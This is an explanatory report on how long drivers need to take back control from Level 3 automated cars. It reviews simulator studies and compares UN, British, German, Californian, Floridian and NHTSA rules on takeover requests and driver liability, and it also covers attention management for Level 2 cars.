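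A slower response can be a better one. Tanshi and Söffker tested 83 people in a driving simulator, including a scene in which they approached a stationary car on a motorway at 130 km/h. Two groups had the same time budgets of 4 to 6 seconds, but one also saw an image showing where the hazard was. In the stationary-car scene, that group took longer to respond, averaging 3.64 seconds against 2.89, but had two crashes against six. The crash numbers are small, but a rule that rewarded the fastest input would have favoured the group that crashed more.

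In *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang (2026) analyzes a simulator experiment and suggests that drivers' quickest reactions, such as looking up and pressing the takeover button, depended mostly on how aware they were of the situation. The quality of the takeover depended more on *spare capacity*, meaning how far the driver's ability exceeds the demands of the task. A driver may therefore react promptly but have too little spare capacity to handle a crowded road well.

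### How much margin drivers need

The takeover buffer, the part of the time budget left after the driver's first input, has to cover this further work. In their review, Liang and colleagues estimated the buffer from ten experiments by subtracting the takeover time from the time budget the researchers recommended. The buffer averaged 6.00 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. The two add up to 8.65 seconds, a little less than the ten seconds Widen and Koopman propose.

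These experiments give some support for a ten-second budget, but the support is weaker than it looks. The recommended budgets ranged from 7 to 15 seconds. In eight of the ten experiments, the recommendation was at least as long as the longest budget the researchers tried, so they could not tell whether drivers would have done better with more time.

The same team also studied buffers in a simulator. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) asked 57 drivers to take over nine times at 100 km/h, with three levels of traffic and three versions of a memory task. The request always came seven seconds before the car would reach a collision blocking its lane, so a driver who first steered after two seconds had a five-second buffer.

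Nobody crashed. Drivers with buffers of five to six seconds generally did best. They steered and braked less sharply, felt less at risk and were more satisfied with their driving. A six-second buffer was hardly better than a five-second one. Drivers who finished avoiding the hazard less than a second after their first input tended to rush, and Liang and colleagues treat one second as the bare minimum.

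But the time budget never changed, so only people who reacted quickly could have a long buffer. They may have driven more smoothly because they were better drivers or faced an easier scene, rather than because they had more time left. An experiment that also varied the budget could separate these explanations.

After each takeover, the drivers also stated how much more or less time they would have liked. Their answers closely followed a straight line:

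*preferred time budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds*

A driver who takes 2 seconds to respond would like about 7.9 seconds in total, and one who takes 5 seconds would like 10.4. By this formula, a ten-second budget satisfies drivers who take up to about 4.5 seconds to respond. But all the drivers had avoided the crash with seven seconds, so the formula describes how much time people find comfortable. A blame time only has to guarantee that people have had a fair chance to drive safely, even if they would have liked longer.

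### Why more notice brings slower responses

Drivers with longer time budgets usually take longer to respond. Gold and colleagues (2013), Dogan and colleagues (2021), Shahini and colleagues (2023) and Wu and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in experiments, and Liang and colleagues collect their figures in a review.

| Experiment | Time budgets tested (seconds) | Average takeover times (seconds) |
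|---|---|---|
| Gold and colleagues | 5, 7 | 2.10, 2.89 |
| Dogan and colleagues | 4, 8 | 2.28, 2.80 |
| Shahini and colleagues | 5, 8, 10 | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 |
| Wu and colleagues | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 |

Drivers do not always respond more slowly when they have more time. Clark and Feng (2017) found slightly faster responses with a budget of 7.5 seconds than with 4.5. When drivers do take longer, they use only part of the extra time. In the experiment by Dogan and colleagues, four more seconds of budget added about half a second to the takeover time, which left drivers about three and a half more seconds of buffer.

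A driver who looks up and sees a barrier close ahead will brake at once, while one who sees an open road can check the mirrors first. Some delay in taking over is therefore useful, and Liang and colleagues note that drivers overreact when they are given very little time. But a driver who sees no reason for the takeover request may think it is a false alarm. Tanshi and Söffker describe an earlier experiment in which drivers travelling at 70 to 80 km/h had eight seconds to deal with simple situations and put off responding.

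Liang and colleagues expect takeovers to improve as the time budget grows, up to a peak, and then gradually worsen as drivers lose their sense of urgency. This inverted U is a rough curve drawn from many different experiments, and nobody has yet measured where the peak lies for a given driver and road.

This pattern makes published takeover times harder to use in law. A three-second average under a seven-second budget partly reflects time pressure, so drivers who have more notice and take four seconds are not necessarily careless. These experiments also do not show that a long blame time would slow drivers down, because none of the drivers had a legal deadline.

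Splitting the warning into two stages may give drivers more notice without making the request seem pointless. In a simulator experiment with 41 drivers, Lu had the car ask them to watch the road when it was 12 seconds from a zebra crossing. If pedestrians then stepped out, the car issued a takeover request 5 seconds before it would hit them. The drivers looked at the road when asked and took over better than when they received only the takeover request. They also reported less workload and more trust in the system.

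A law would have to specify which of these signals starts the blame time. If a ten-second blame time started at the first prompt, the driver's protection would end only about three seconds after the takeover request. Starting the blame time at the takeover request seems fairer, because until then the driver has only been asked to look.

### From simulators to real roads

Most of these results come from simulators, where drivers may behave differently. In *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, Pipkorn (2022) gives several reasons. Simulators may omit or poorly reproduce the motion and visual cues that people use to judge whether an obstacle is moving and how hard they are braking. Drivers also know they cannot get hurt, so they may take more risks. And researchers tend to use simulators for the most dangerous scenes, which they could not ethically stage on a road.

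These differences could make simulator times too long or too short. A participant who feels safe may be slow to put down a tablet, while one who faces a staged emergency may respond faster than a driver given a routine request on a quiet motorway.

Liang and colleagues compare the pooled average of 2.72 seconds with road data from Favarò and colleagues (2019), who examined 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from tests in California. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds. But these were test drivers whose job was to watch the automation, so their shorter times are a poor guide to how quickly a customer watching a film would take back control.

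Pipkorn's work comes closer to ordinary Level 3 use. In four experiments on a test track and public roads, a hidden person drove while the participant experienced the car as automated. Everyone who had been using the simulated automated driving responded to the takeover request. When the request came before a conflict on the test track, nobody crashed, although a notable number of participants had crashed in the same situation when they were supervising and received no request. Pipkorn could not confirm the severe delays and poor driving seen in simulators.

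For up to 15 seconds after the request to take over, drivers looked at the road ahead less than in ordinary manual driving. Some of their glances away had a purpose, such as checking the instrument panel, and looking away did not lead to crashes. Still, a ten-second blame time could run out while a driver who has responded properly is dividing their attention between the road and the car.

The track results support giving drivers clear and early requests, but they do not establish how long a blame time should be. A few experiments without a crash cannot rule out a failure that happens once in a thousand takeovers, and a law that covers millions of trips has to account for such rare failures.

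### How many drivers ten seconds would cover

The choice of interval depends heavily on the slowest drivers, as an invented example shows. Suppose that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve and the times themselves have a long slow tail. Let the median be 5 seconds and the spread of the logarithms, sigma, be 0.5. The time within which a given share of drivers have responded is then

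*time = median × e^(sigma × z)*

where *z* is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to that share on a bell curve. For 99 per cent of drivers, *z* is about 2.33, and the time comes to about 16 seconds. Ten seconds is twice the median, and about 8 per cent of drivers would take longer than that.

A median of 5 seconds is longer than most of the averages above. It might describe drivers who are absorbed in something and see no emergency. With a median of 3 seconds and the same sigma, fewer than 1 per cent of drivers would take more than 10 seconds.

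Both calculations stop at the driver's first input. The next table adds time for the driver to make the car safe, using either the one-second minimum from the simulator experiment by Liang and colleagues or the five seconds associated with good takeovers. It applies each margin to all drivers, although they probably need different amounts of time.

| Margin after the first input | Drivers not ready at 10 seconds, if the median is 3 seconds | Drivers not ready at 10 seconds, if the median is 5 seconds | Time that covers 99% of drivers, for medians of 3 and 5 seconds |
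|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 8% | 9.6 and 16 seconds |
| 1 second | 1.4% | 12% | 10.6 and 17 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 15% | 50% | 14.6 and 21 seconds |

The ten-second proposal looks sound if drivers respond fairly quickly and need little time afterwards. If they respond more slowly and need the full five seconds, half of them would lose their protection before they were ready. The experiments do not show which row is most accurate, because researchers have measured first inputs far more often than readiness.

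The car also travels farther during a longer interval. In ten seconds, it covers 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. In 16 seconds at 130 km/h, it covers 578 metres. Slowing down before the driver takes over reduces the distance. A car that slows evenly from 130 to 60 km/h over ten seconds covers about 264 metres, almost 100 metres less than at a constant 130 km/h.

### Fixed and adaptive intervals

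Since takeover times vary so much, some researchers want the car to work out a suitable time budget for each takeover. Tanshi and Söffker propose a formula that adds up the demands on the driver:

*time budget = reaction time + experience allowance + 1.9 × other road users + 0.2 × junctions + speed allowance + handheld-device allowance − repeat allowance*

The reaction time is at most 0.3 seconds. The experience allowance ranges from 1 second for people who drive a lot to 2 seconds for those who drive least, and the speed allowance ranges from 0.25 to 1 second. Holding a device adds about 2.7 seconds, and having already taken over once subtracts 0.4 seconds.

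A driver with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and an experience allowance of 1.5 seconds has a time budget of 0.2 + 1.5 + 3.8 + 1 = 6.5 seconds when the car is approaching a stationary vehicle at 130 km/h and there are two other road users to consider. The budget is 8.7 seconds with a phone in hand and a closing speed of 80 km/h, and 1.75 seconds for a repeat takeover to leave the motorway at 50 km/h.

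The formula makes the reasons for a longer budget explicit, but there is little evidence for its numbers. Tanshi and Söffker compared a fixed budget of 7 seconds with budgets of 4 to 6 seconds, and all nine crashes happened with the shorter budgets. They then assumed that 7 seconds was right for the slowest and least experienced driver and solved for the remaining terms, which gave 1.9 seconds for each road user. They tested no budget longer than 7 seconds, and their participants were mostly alert and 26 years old on average. A budget of 1.75 seconds would also be shorter than the average takeover time in nearly every experiment above.

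In their simulator paper, Liang and colleagues suggest a simpler method. The car predicts the driver's takeover time and adds 6.35 seconds if the prediction is 3 seconds or less, or 5.30 seconds if it is more. The average difference between the resulting time budgets and what the drivers had asked for was 13 per cent smaller than with a fixed 7 seconds. But nobody has yet driven with these budgets, and the rule can give a slower driver less time. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3 seconds would get 9.35 seconds, while one with 3.1 seconds would get 8.4.

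Any such method also needs a good prediction before the request. According to the review by Liang and colleagues, steering and pedal sensors are widely validated for this purpose, but the evidence for eye-tracking cameras and heart-rate monitors is still emerging. Liang limits the idea to takeovers that the car can plan, such as at roadworks or the end of a motorway zone. If the car ahead brakes suddenly, the system has no time to give the driver and must respond by itself.

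Adapting the time budget makes sense for safety. A car that detects a tired driver in heavy traffic should ask them to take over earlier, and Tanshi and Söffker suggest that it could give extra help if the driver is unlikely to manage in time. Using the same calculation to decide when the driver can be blamed is much less attractive.

A fixed blame time is wrong for some drivers, but everyone can know it before they set off, and a court can apply it using two recorded times.

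With an adaptive blame time, the manufacturer's software would determine how long its own customer was protected from blame. If it predicted a takeover time of 3 seconds for someone who needed 9, the driver would bear the legal risk of the error. Experienced drivers would get less protection than novices, and no driver could easily tell during the handover how much time they had. The court would have to examine the prediction and the sensor data behind it, which would require much of the expert evidence that a simple rule was supposed to avoid.

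Liang and colleagues expect disputes over blame even if only the time budget adapts. A driver who had too little time could blame the system's design. If the budget was generous, the manufacturer could call the driver negligent for not responding, and the driver could reply that months of generous budgets had encouraged complacency. They conclude that such cases will depend heavily on the car's event data recorder, and that the industry needs a standard way to interpret its logs.

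A sensible compromise would be to let the car adapt its time budget while the law sets a fixed minimum for blame time. The car could request a takeover 14 seconds ahead when it predicts a slow response, but the driver's legal protection would last at least ten seconds even when it predicts a fast one. If the car predicted that the driver would need longer than the minimum, the driver should be able to use that prediction as evidence. Manufacturers would then have some reason to underestimate takeover times, so regulators would need to check the predictions against actual times.

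## The intervals that laws and regulations set

United Nations rules require the car to keep driving for ten seconds after a takeover request, but this interval does not determine who is to blame for a crash. British and German statutes address the driver's responsibility, but neither country's statute specifies a number of seconds.

### Ten seconds in the UN rules

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, the type of Level 3 system that BMW and Mercedes-Benz sold in Germany. It applies to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version, in force since January 2021, capped the speed at 60 km/h. An amendment raised the cap to 130 km/h in January 2023 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for the 01 series of amendments*, 2022).

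If the driver does not respond to a takeover request (the regulation's "transition demand"), events follow this order:

- At 0 seconds the car shows a visual signal, together with a sound, a vibration or both. Any film or game on the car's own screen stops.
- By 4 seconds the warning has to escalate and include something the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat or a tug of the belt.
- Until at least 10 seconds the system goes on driving. It may slow down, but it may not stop unless something such as an obstacle requires it.
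- At 10 seconds or later the minimal risk manoeuvre begins. The hazard lights come on and the car brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 metres per second, per second.

The system stays in control while it brakes, so the driver often has more than ten seconds before the system stops driving. Braking at the limit of 4 m/s² takes about 4 seconds from 60 km/h and 9 seconds from 130 km/h, so the driver has roughly 14 seconds in total at the lower speed and 19 at the higher one.

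For an event the car can foresee, such as the end of the permitted stretch of motorway, it must issue its request early enough to stop before that point even if the driver never responds. At a constant 130 km/h, it needs at least 361 metres for the ten seconds and 163 metres for braking, or about 524 metres in all. At 60 km/h, the total is about 200 metres.

For an event that is unknown in advance, such as a load falling from a lorry, the car has to issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. The regulation requires a forward sensor range of at least 46 metres in a car limited to 60 km/h, and at least 150 metres in one capable of 130 km/h. At constant speed, the car would cover those distances in 2.8 and 4.2 seconds, so the hazard may be far less than ten seconds away when the car issues the request. Until the driver takes over, the car has to deal with the hazard itself, with full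 emergency braking if necessary, and the regulation forbids it to cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

The car may begin the minimal risk manoeuvre at once if it suffers a severe failure, such as a loss of electrical power, a brake fault or a sudden loss of tyre pressure. The manufacturer must declare in advance which failures it will treat this way. After such a failure, the system must still aim for a safe handover but may no longer be able to meet the regulation's other requirements, so the driver can get the least help from the car when taking over is hardest.

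The car must also check that the driver is available. It must issue a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also monitor signs of wakefulness, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If fewer than two of these signs have confirmed that the driver is available in the last 30 seconds, the car gives a distinctive warning. It issues a takeover request if the driver doesn't respond to the warning within 15 seconds.

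Because these limits run one after another, a driver who falls asleep just after passing the checks might sleep for 45 seconds before the request and for at least another ten before the car begins to stop. At 130 km/h, the car would travel about 1.6 kilometres in the first 45 seconds. That is acceptable only if the system can drive without help for that long.

Under the regulation, a first touch of the controls is not enough by itself to count as taking over. Pressing the brake without holding the wheel slows the car and triggers a takeover request, but does not switch the system off. A driver who only takes hold of the wheel after a request regains control only if the car confirms that they are attentive, for example because they are looking mainly at the road or checking the mirrors. Steering firmly enough also switches the system off. These rules stop the car from handing over to someone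 who has grabbed the wheel while still looking at a phone, but meeting them does not prove that the driver understands the traffic.

Every such car must carry a recorder that logs when the system switches on and off, when it issues a takeover request and why, and when it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre. It must record times to the nearest second, with an accuracy of plus or minus one second. A constant clock error would cancel out when a court subtracts the time of the request from the time of the crash, but rounding would not. Although a court could easily tell a crash 7 seconds after the request from one at 12 seconds, it might not be able to tell one at 9.9 seconds from one at 10.1, and under a ten-second blame time the whole claim could depend on that difference. A legislature that adopts a fixed blame time should require finer timestamps or give the driver the benefit of the doubt.

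The regulation sets conditions for approving the car, and its introduction leaves the rules on driver behaviour to each country. It does not make the manufacturer liable for a crash in the first ten seconds or the driver liable for one afterwards, but a court could still use it as evidence. If the car stopped driving after six seconds without a severe failure, the manufacturer broke a safety rule, which would help an injured person show negligence or a defect.

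**A new regulation in 2027.** The ten-second minimum may not apply to every future Level 3 car. In June 2026 a UN forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The package includes Regulation 185, which also covers systems that still need a person to take over. The regulation is not yet in force. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), countries have six months from 30 July to object, and it will fail only if more than a fifth of them do.

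Regulation 185 relies more on the manufacturer's safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, than on pass-or-fail tests, according to meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). The system must check that the user is ready before it transfers control, and must bring the car to a safe state if nobody responds, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a summary by a vehicle-security company. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would exempt lane keeping systems approved under Regulation 185 from Regulation 157. Manufacturers who took that route might have to justify their own handover time instead of meeting a fixed minimum. Intervals at high speed could be longer as a result, but drivers would find it harder to know what to expect from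 an unfamiliar car.

The FIA, which represents motoring clubs around the world, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that legal responsibility should not pass to the user while the automated system is driving.

### Immunity from prosecution in Britain

Britain has come closest to enacting a blame time, though only for criminal law. Its *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a legal role called the *user-in-charge*. This is someone in an authorised vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not doing so because its self-driving feature is engaged. The law firm SHMA explains that the company behind the vehicle, the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how it drives.

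The Act's second part, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), sets the rules for the user-in-charge, who commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven. If the vehicle speeds or runs into a queue of traffic, the police cannot prosecute the user-in-charge for careless or dangerous driving.

After a transition demand, this immunity lasts until the end of a *transition period*. The Act leaves the length of this period to each vehicle's authorisation instead of fixing it in seconds, and the authorisation must allow enough time for a user to prepare and take control. Two models could therefore have different periods, and their owners would need to know which applied to them.

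When the period ends, the user loses the immunity but does not automatically become guilty of an offence. The Act then treats the user as an ordinary driver, but not as having caused vehicle behaviour that they did not in fact cause. A prosecutor would still have to prove that a user who sat and did nothing had committed an offence, such as careless driving. The Act is therefore narrower than the description by the law firm Shoosmiths, which gives the end of a transition demand as a prime example of when the user will be liable for offences by the vehicle.

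The Act also covers a case that Widen and Koopman's ten-second proposal leaves unclear, in which the driver takes the wheel early. The driver stops being the user-in-charge on taking control, but during the transition period they stay immune for the results of what the vehicle did beforehand, unless their own driving then falls below that of a careful and competent driver. A driver who takes the wheel at 4 seconds and clips a barrier that the car was already about to hit would probably be protected, but one who accelerates into a road worker would not.

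The other is a vehicle that breaches its authorisation requirements after the transition period has ended. For example, if the user doesn't respond and the car stops in a dangerous place, in breach of the requirements for dealing with an unresponsive user, the user keeps the immunity for an offence that results from that breach.

There are several exceptions:

- The immunity does not cover the driver's own condition or qualifications, so a user-in-charge must still be sober and hold a licence.
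- It does not cover unpaid tolls, or parking offences if the user chooses to leave the vehicle where it has stopped.
- It does not cover someone who tampers with the vehicle to make the feature work where it should not, or who knows that another person has done so.

A user who relies on the immunity has to prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. For most people, the only good evidence will be the vehicle's records. Someone who argues that the vehicle broke the rules after the deadline only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

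Civil claims follow a separate statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured vehicle causes a crash while lawfully driving itself, the insurer pays the injured person and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. The injured person can therefore be paid without first establishing what the driver should have done in the seconds after a takeover request.

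Drivers cannot use the new immunity yet. The government said in June 2025 that it aimed to implement the 2024 Act in the second half of 2027. It gave priority to permits for driverless taxi and bus services, which have no user-in-charge to take over. The immunity's usefulness will depend on the detailed rules for private cars. A ten-second transition period would protect most of the drivers in the takeover experiments at least until they first steered or braked, but a four-second period would end before many of them did so.

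### The German duty to take over without delay

Germany allowed Level 3 driving much earlier. New sections 1a and 1b of its Road Traffic Act took effect on 21 June 2017, according to a research paper from the Bundestag, the German parliament. The statute, as published by Haufe, treats the person who switches the system on and uses it as the driver, even while they are not steering. British law also treats a user-in-charge as the driver for most purposes, but gives them an immunity that the German statute does not.

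Section 1b lets the driver turn away from the traffic and the controls, provided they remain alert enough to take over. They must resume control *unverzüglich*, or without delay, when the system issues a takeover request. They must also do so when they realise that the conditions for using the system no longer hold, or when the circumstances make this so obvious that they ought to realise it. The duty can therefore begin before any takeover request, for example when a tyre bursts.

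Another Bundestag document explains that "without delay" means "without culpable hesitation" rather than instantly, and that courts have to judge each case individually. Under that test, eight seconds could be acceptable for a driver who looked up at once and needed time to understand a crowded road, while four might be too many for one who saw the barrier but finished typing a message. This is fairer to individuals than a fixed time limit, but less predictable.

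Section 1a of the statute also requires that the system be able to tell the driver to take over with "sufficient time reserve" before it gives up control. The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) complained in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017) that the draft law did not define a timely request, but Parliament left the term undefined. The UN regulation now partly fills this gap for lane keeping systems, since a car that meets it will normally keep driving for at least ten seconds after the request. A German driver could argue that a response within that time was prompt enough, but section 1b does not guarantee that a court would agree.

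Other rules soften the effect on people hurt in a crash. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable even without fault, and compulsory insurance covers the claim. The driver is liable only if at fault, but the law presumes fault unless the driver disproves it. A 2026 Bundestag research paper lists both forms of liability alongside section 63a, which requires the car to store data as evidence.

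Under section 63a, the car must record its position and the time whenever control passes between the driver and the system, the system requests a takeover, or the system has a technical fault. After a crash, the keeper must arrange for the data to reach any third party who needs it for a claim. The data must normally be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in a crash. Because German drivers have to disprove their own fault, this record is probably their best protection. It can show when the system requested a takeover, but not whether the driver heard the request or what they could see.

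### American handover laws and reporting windows

In the United States the rules depend on the state, and the statutes in California and Florida lead to different results. California's Vehicle Code requires an automated vehicle to alert the operator if its technology fails. The vehicle must then either require the operator to take control or be able to come to a complete stop if they do not. The code defines the operator as the person in the driver's seat, so someone watching a film in that seat of a Level 3 car is still its operator. California also requires the car to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision.

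Florida has a similar rule on alerts, but its traffic law treats the automated driving system as the operator while it is engaged, whether or not a person is in the vehicle. This helps a driver who receives a traffic ticket. It is less clear whether it helps a driver who is sued for damages, because the provision applies to the state's traffic chapter. Neither state gives the driver a fixed number of seconds to respond to a request.

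The question has mattered in practice mainly in California and Nevada, where Mercedes-Benz offered Drive Pilot. In 2022 the American motoring press reported that the company would take legal responsibility while the system was engaged. Koopman reads the company's statements as accepting responsibility for product defects, which the law already imposes on every manufacturer, but not a driver's duty of care for how the car drives. Under either reading, it is unclear who is responsible in the seconds after a takeover request, because a manufacturer can accept liability for a malfunction and still argue that the driver responded too slowly.

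NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if the automation was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash began. A crash meets this condition even if the system switched off one second before impact, as in the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA examined in 2022. The order also counts an attempt to switch the automation on that the car rejected.

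Companies have five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automation at Level 3 and above, the five-day deadline also applies to a crash after which a vehicle has to be towed away. Companies report less serious crashes at these levels monthly if they meet a lower threshold, such as property damage of more than $1,000.

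NHTSA uses the 30-second window to identify crashes worth investigating, not to determine who caused them, since a driver might have had full control for 25 of those seconds. The window is still a sensible model for collecting evidence, because it is three times as long as the proposed blame time and so covers events before the request as well as after it. The order took effect on 16 June 2025 and is due to last three years from its issue in April 2025. According to the US Department of Transportation, NHTSA asked the White House budget office in 2026 to approve three more years of data collection.

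### Few cars left to test the rules

Hardly anyone can now buy a car to which these handover rules apply. Drive Pilot reached American customers in late 2023 and was the only system there that let private owners look away from the road (Dnistran, *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*). Mercedes-Benz withdrew it in January 2026, at least temporarily. Stellantis, the maker of Jeep and Peugeot, had shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025 (S&P Global, 2026).

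Part of the difficulty was that the slow systems were not very useful. According to S&P Global, Level 3 cost €6,000 to €7,000 in Germany, and customers were disappointed by its limits and by how often it switched off. Joachim Post, BMW's head of development, said in March 2026 that the company, which had cited weak demand, would return to Level 3 if a viable business model emerged. Mercedes-Benz had raised Drive Pilot's top speed to 95 km/h in Germany, but Carscoops reported that it stayed at 60 km/h in the United States while the company waited for approval.

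The UN rules help explain why a more useful system, one that works at higher speeds, is expensive. A car approved for 130 km/h must detect objects more than three times as far away as one approved for 60 km/h, and it travels more than twice as far while it waits for the driver to respond. Mercedes-Benz representatives told WardsAuto that the company is working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 130 km/h (81 mph). If it succeeds, the UN handover rules will have to work in much harder conditions than traffic jams.

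For now, Mercedes-Benz is replacing Drive Pilot with MB.Drive Assist Pro, which electrive compares to Tesla's supervised system. Because it is a Level 2 system, the British immunity would not cover its driver, and neither the German right to look away nor the UN's ten-second interval applies. Courts will also have fewer Level 3 crashes to help them decide what "without delay" or a reasonable response means. This strengthens the case for setting the interval by statute before faster systems arrive.

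### One crash under each rule

The rules start from different events and affect the driver in different ways.

| Rule | Trigger | Length | Consequence for the driver | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Takeover request | At least 10 seconds before the minimal risk manoeuvre | None directly, since the duty is on the car | Severe failures, when the car may begin to stop at once |
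| UK Automated Vehicles Act (immunity not yet in force) | Takeover request | A transition period set through the vehicle's authorisation | Immunity from driving offences until the period ends | Tampering, tolls, some parking and the driver's own condition; immunity can continue if the vehicle breaks its requirements |
| German Road Traffic Act | Takeover request, or obvious circumstances | "Without delay" | Liability for culpable hesitation, with fault presumed | No liability if the driver disproves fault |
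| California Vehicle Code | Alert after a failure | None stated | The person in the driver's seat remains the operator | None specific to the handover |
| Florida traffic law | Alert after a failure | None stated | The system counts as the operator while engaged | Effect on civil claims unclear |
| NHTSA reporting order | A crash | 30 seconds back from the start of the crash | None, since the company has to report | Crashes below the reporting thresholds |

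Suppose a Level 3 car travelling at 54 km/h issues a takeover request for roadworks. The driver, who is sober and licensed, looks up from a film but does not touch the controls. Seven seconds after the request, the car, still driving itself, hits a road worker, who goes to hospital.

Under the UN regulation, the car should still have been driving at 7 seconds, and its warning should have escalated at least 3 seconds earlier. The car should also have braked. From 54 km/h, it needs about 23 metres to stop when braking at 5 m/s², and its sensors must have a range of at least 46 metres. Unless the worker stepped out at the last moment, the crash suggests that the car failed to meet the regulation. The authority that approved the car would deal with any such failure, but the regulation does not cover who compensates the worker.

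If the British immunity were in force and the transition period were ten seconds, the driver could not be convicted of careless driving. With a five-second period, the immunity would have ended two seconds before the crash, and a prosecutor could argue that a careful driver would have braked by then. The insurer would pay the worker in either case.

A German court would ask why the driver did nothing for 7 seconds. The driver might disprove fault if they were still working out which lane was closed, but not if they wanted to see the end of the scene. The worker could claim from the vehicle's keeper without waiting for the court to decide whether the driver was at fault.

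In California, a jury would have to decide whether the driver had acted reasonably, with no fixed period as a guide, and the manufacturer could argue that the 7 seconds were enough time to brake. In Florida, the driver would have a good defense against a traffic ticket, because the system was still engaged and so counted as the operator, but that defense would be less certain if the worker sued. Widen and Koopman's ten-second rule would protect the driver in both states from blame for failing to take over.

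The company would have to report the crash to NHTSA within five days of learning of it, because the car struck a vulnerable road user while the system was engaged. The same requirement would apply if the driver had switched the system off at 6 seconds.

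## How active attention management works

The handover periods in the UN, British and German rules do not help a supervising driver, who may get no takeover request before the car makes a mistake. That driver has to be paying attention already, and active attention management tries to ensure this.

### What the term covers

Koopman argues that people will inevitably become complacent about advanced Level 2 systems, so driver monitoring has to become attention management. The car should help the person stay attentive, and should withhold automation from anyone who does not. If an alert fails, the car should change to what he calls a "safer motion profile". If the person still does not respond adequately, it should stop in a way that suits the surroundings.

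A driver monitoring system only detects distraction, and a new European Union rule shows how far that falls short of managing attention. *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* (Shu, 2026) reports that every new car sold in the EU has needed a distraction warning since July 2026. According to Centrum.cz's *Nová auta v EU dostala dalšího hlídače*, the car must warn a driver whose gaze has stayed in a defined critical area for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds at 20 to 50 km/h. The driver can switch the warning off until the next time the car starts. A car could meet this rule and keep steering at 130 km/h for a driver who ignores every warning.

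Instructions do less still, since a manual cannot respond to what the driver is doing.

An attention alert, unlike a takeover request, reminds a supervising driver of a job they already have. The automation normally keeps working while the driver looks up, and only the last alerts in a sequence tell the driver to take control.

The nearest official term to active attention management is *driver readiness and intervention management*, from ISO's technical specification *Road vehicles* (ISO/TS 5283-1, 2025). It means detecting undesirable driver states and intervening to correct them. ISO divides readiness into availability (being alert and physically able to act), engagement in the driving task, and intention to intervene. A driver can have any of these without the others, which matters for sensors.

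### The control loop

Suppose a Level 2 car is following a van at 130 km/h when its driver looks down to type a message. A car with active attention management would go through these steps:

1. It senses the driver. A camera tracks the eyes and head, and the steering wheel registers the hands.
2. It estimates attentiveness from the last few seconds. A quick look at a mirror should count as attentive, but four seconds on a phone should not.
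3. It chooses an alert, such as a light, a sound or a vibrating seat.
4. It escalates if the driver does not look up.
5. It changes to a safer motion profile, for example by slowing down or leaving a bigger gap.
6. It stops safely if the driver still does not respond.
7. It locks the driver out of the feature for a time.

If the driver looks up at step 3 or 4, the alerts end and the car goes back to sensing.

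The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, has published the most detailed public recommendation for the later steps. In *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* (2020), IIHS recommends that the car first show a brief visual reminder, then a more urgent one with a sound or vibration. Moments later, the car uses visual, sound and vibration alerts together. It then pulses the brakes and increases its distance from the vehicle ahead. Finally, it turns on its hazard lights and slows gradually to a stop, preferably on the hard shoulder. The driver can interrupt the stop by taking back control of the pedals and steering.

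The alerts work only if the driver responds, but a bigger gap helps even if the driver is unconscious. At 130 km/h, increasing the gap from 1.5 to 3 seconds adds 54 metres between the car and the van.

Switching the automation off when a driver ignores repeated alerts is a much worse response, because nobody would be steering if the driver had passed out. IIHS found in 2020 that some systems did this.

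IIHS would lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the trip after any safe stop, or after a maximum number of reminders. This gives drivers who like the feature a reason to respond next time. However, a lockout makes people drive manually just after they have failed to supervise the automation. That seems acceptable for someone who was texting and has put the phone away, but it is harder to defend for someone who is falling asleep. A good design would probably tell a sleepy driver to take a break, and would keep emergency braking and lane-departure warnings working during the lockout.

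### What the sensors miss

No sensor measures attention itself. Each one measures something that usually goes with attention, and so each has gaps.

| What the car measures | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Turning force on the steering wheel | Small steering movements | A weight fixed to the wheel |
| Touch on the steering wheel | Contact with a hand | A driver holding the wheel while reading |
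| Eye direction | A look at a phone or passenger | Eyes behind sunglasses, or a phone held up in line with the road |
| Head direction | A turned or lowered head | Eyes that move while the head stays still |
| Blinking and eyelid closure | Signs of sleepiness | A wide-awake driver who is thinking about something else |
| Heart rate and sweating | Changes in stress or effort | What the driver is stressed about |

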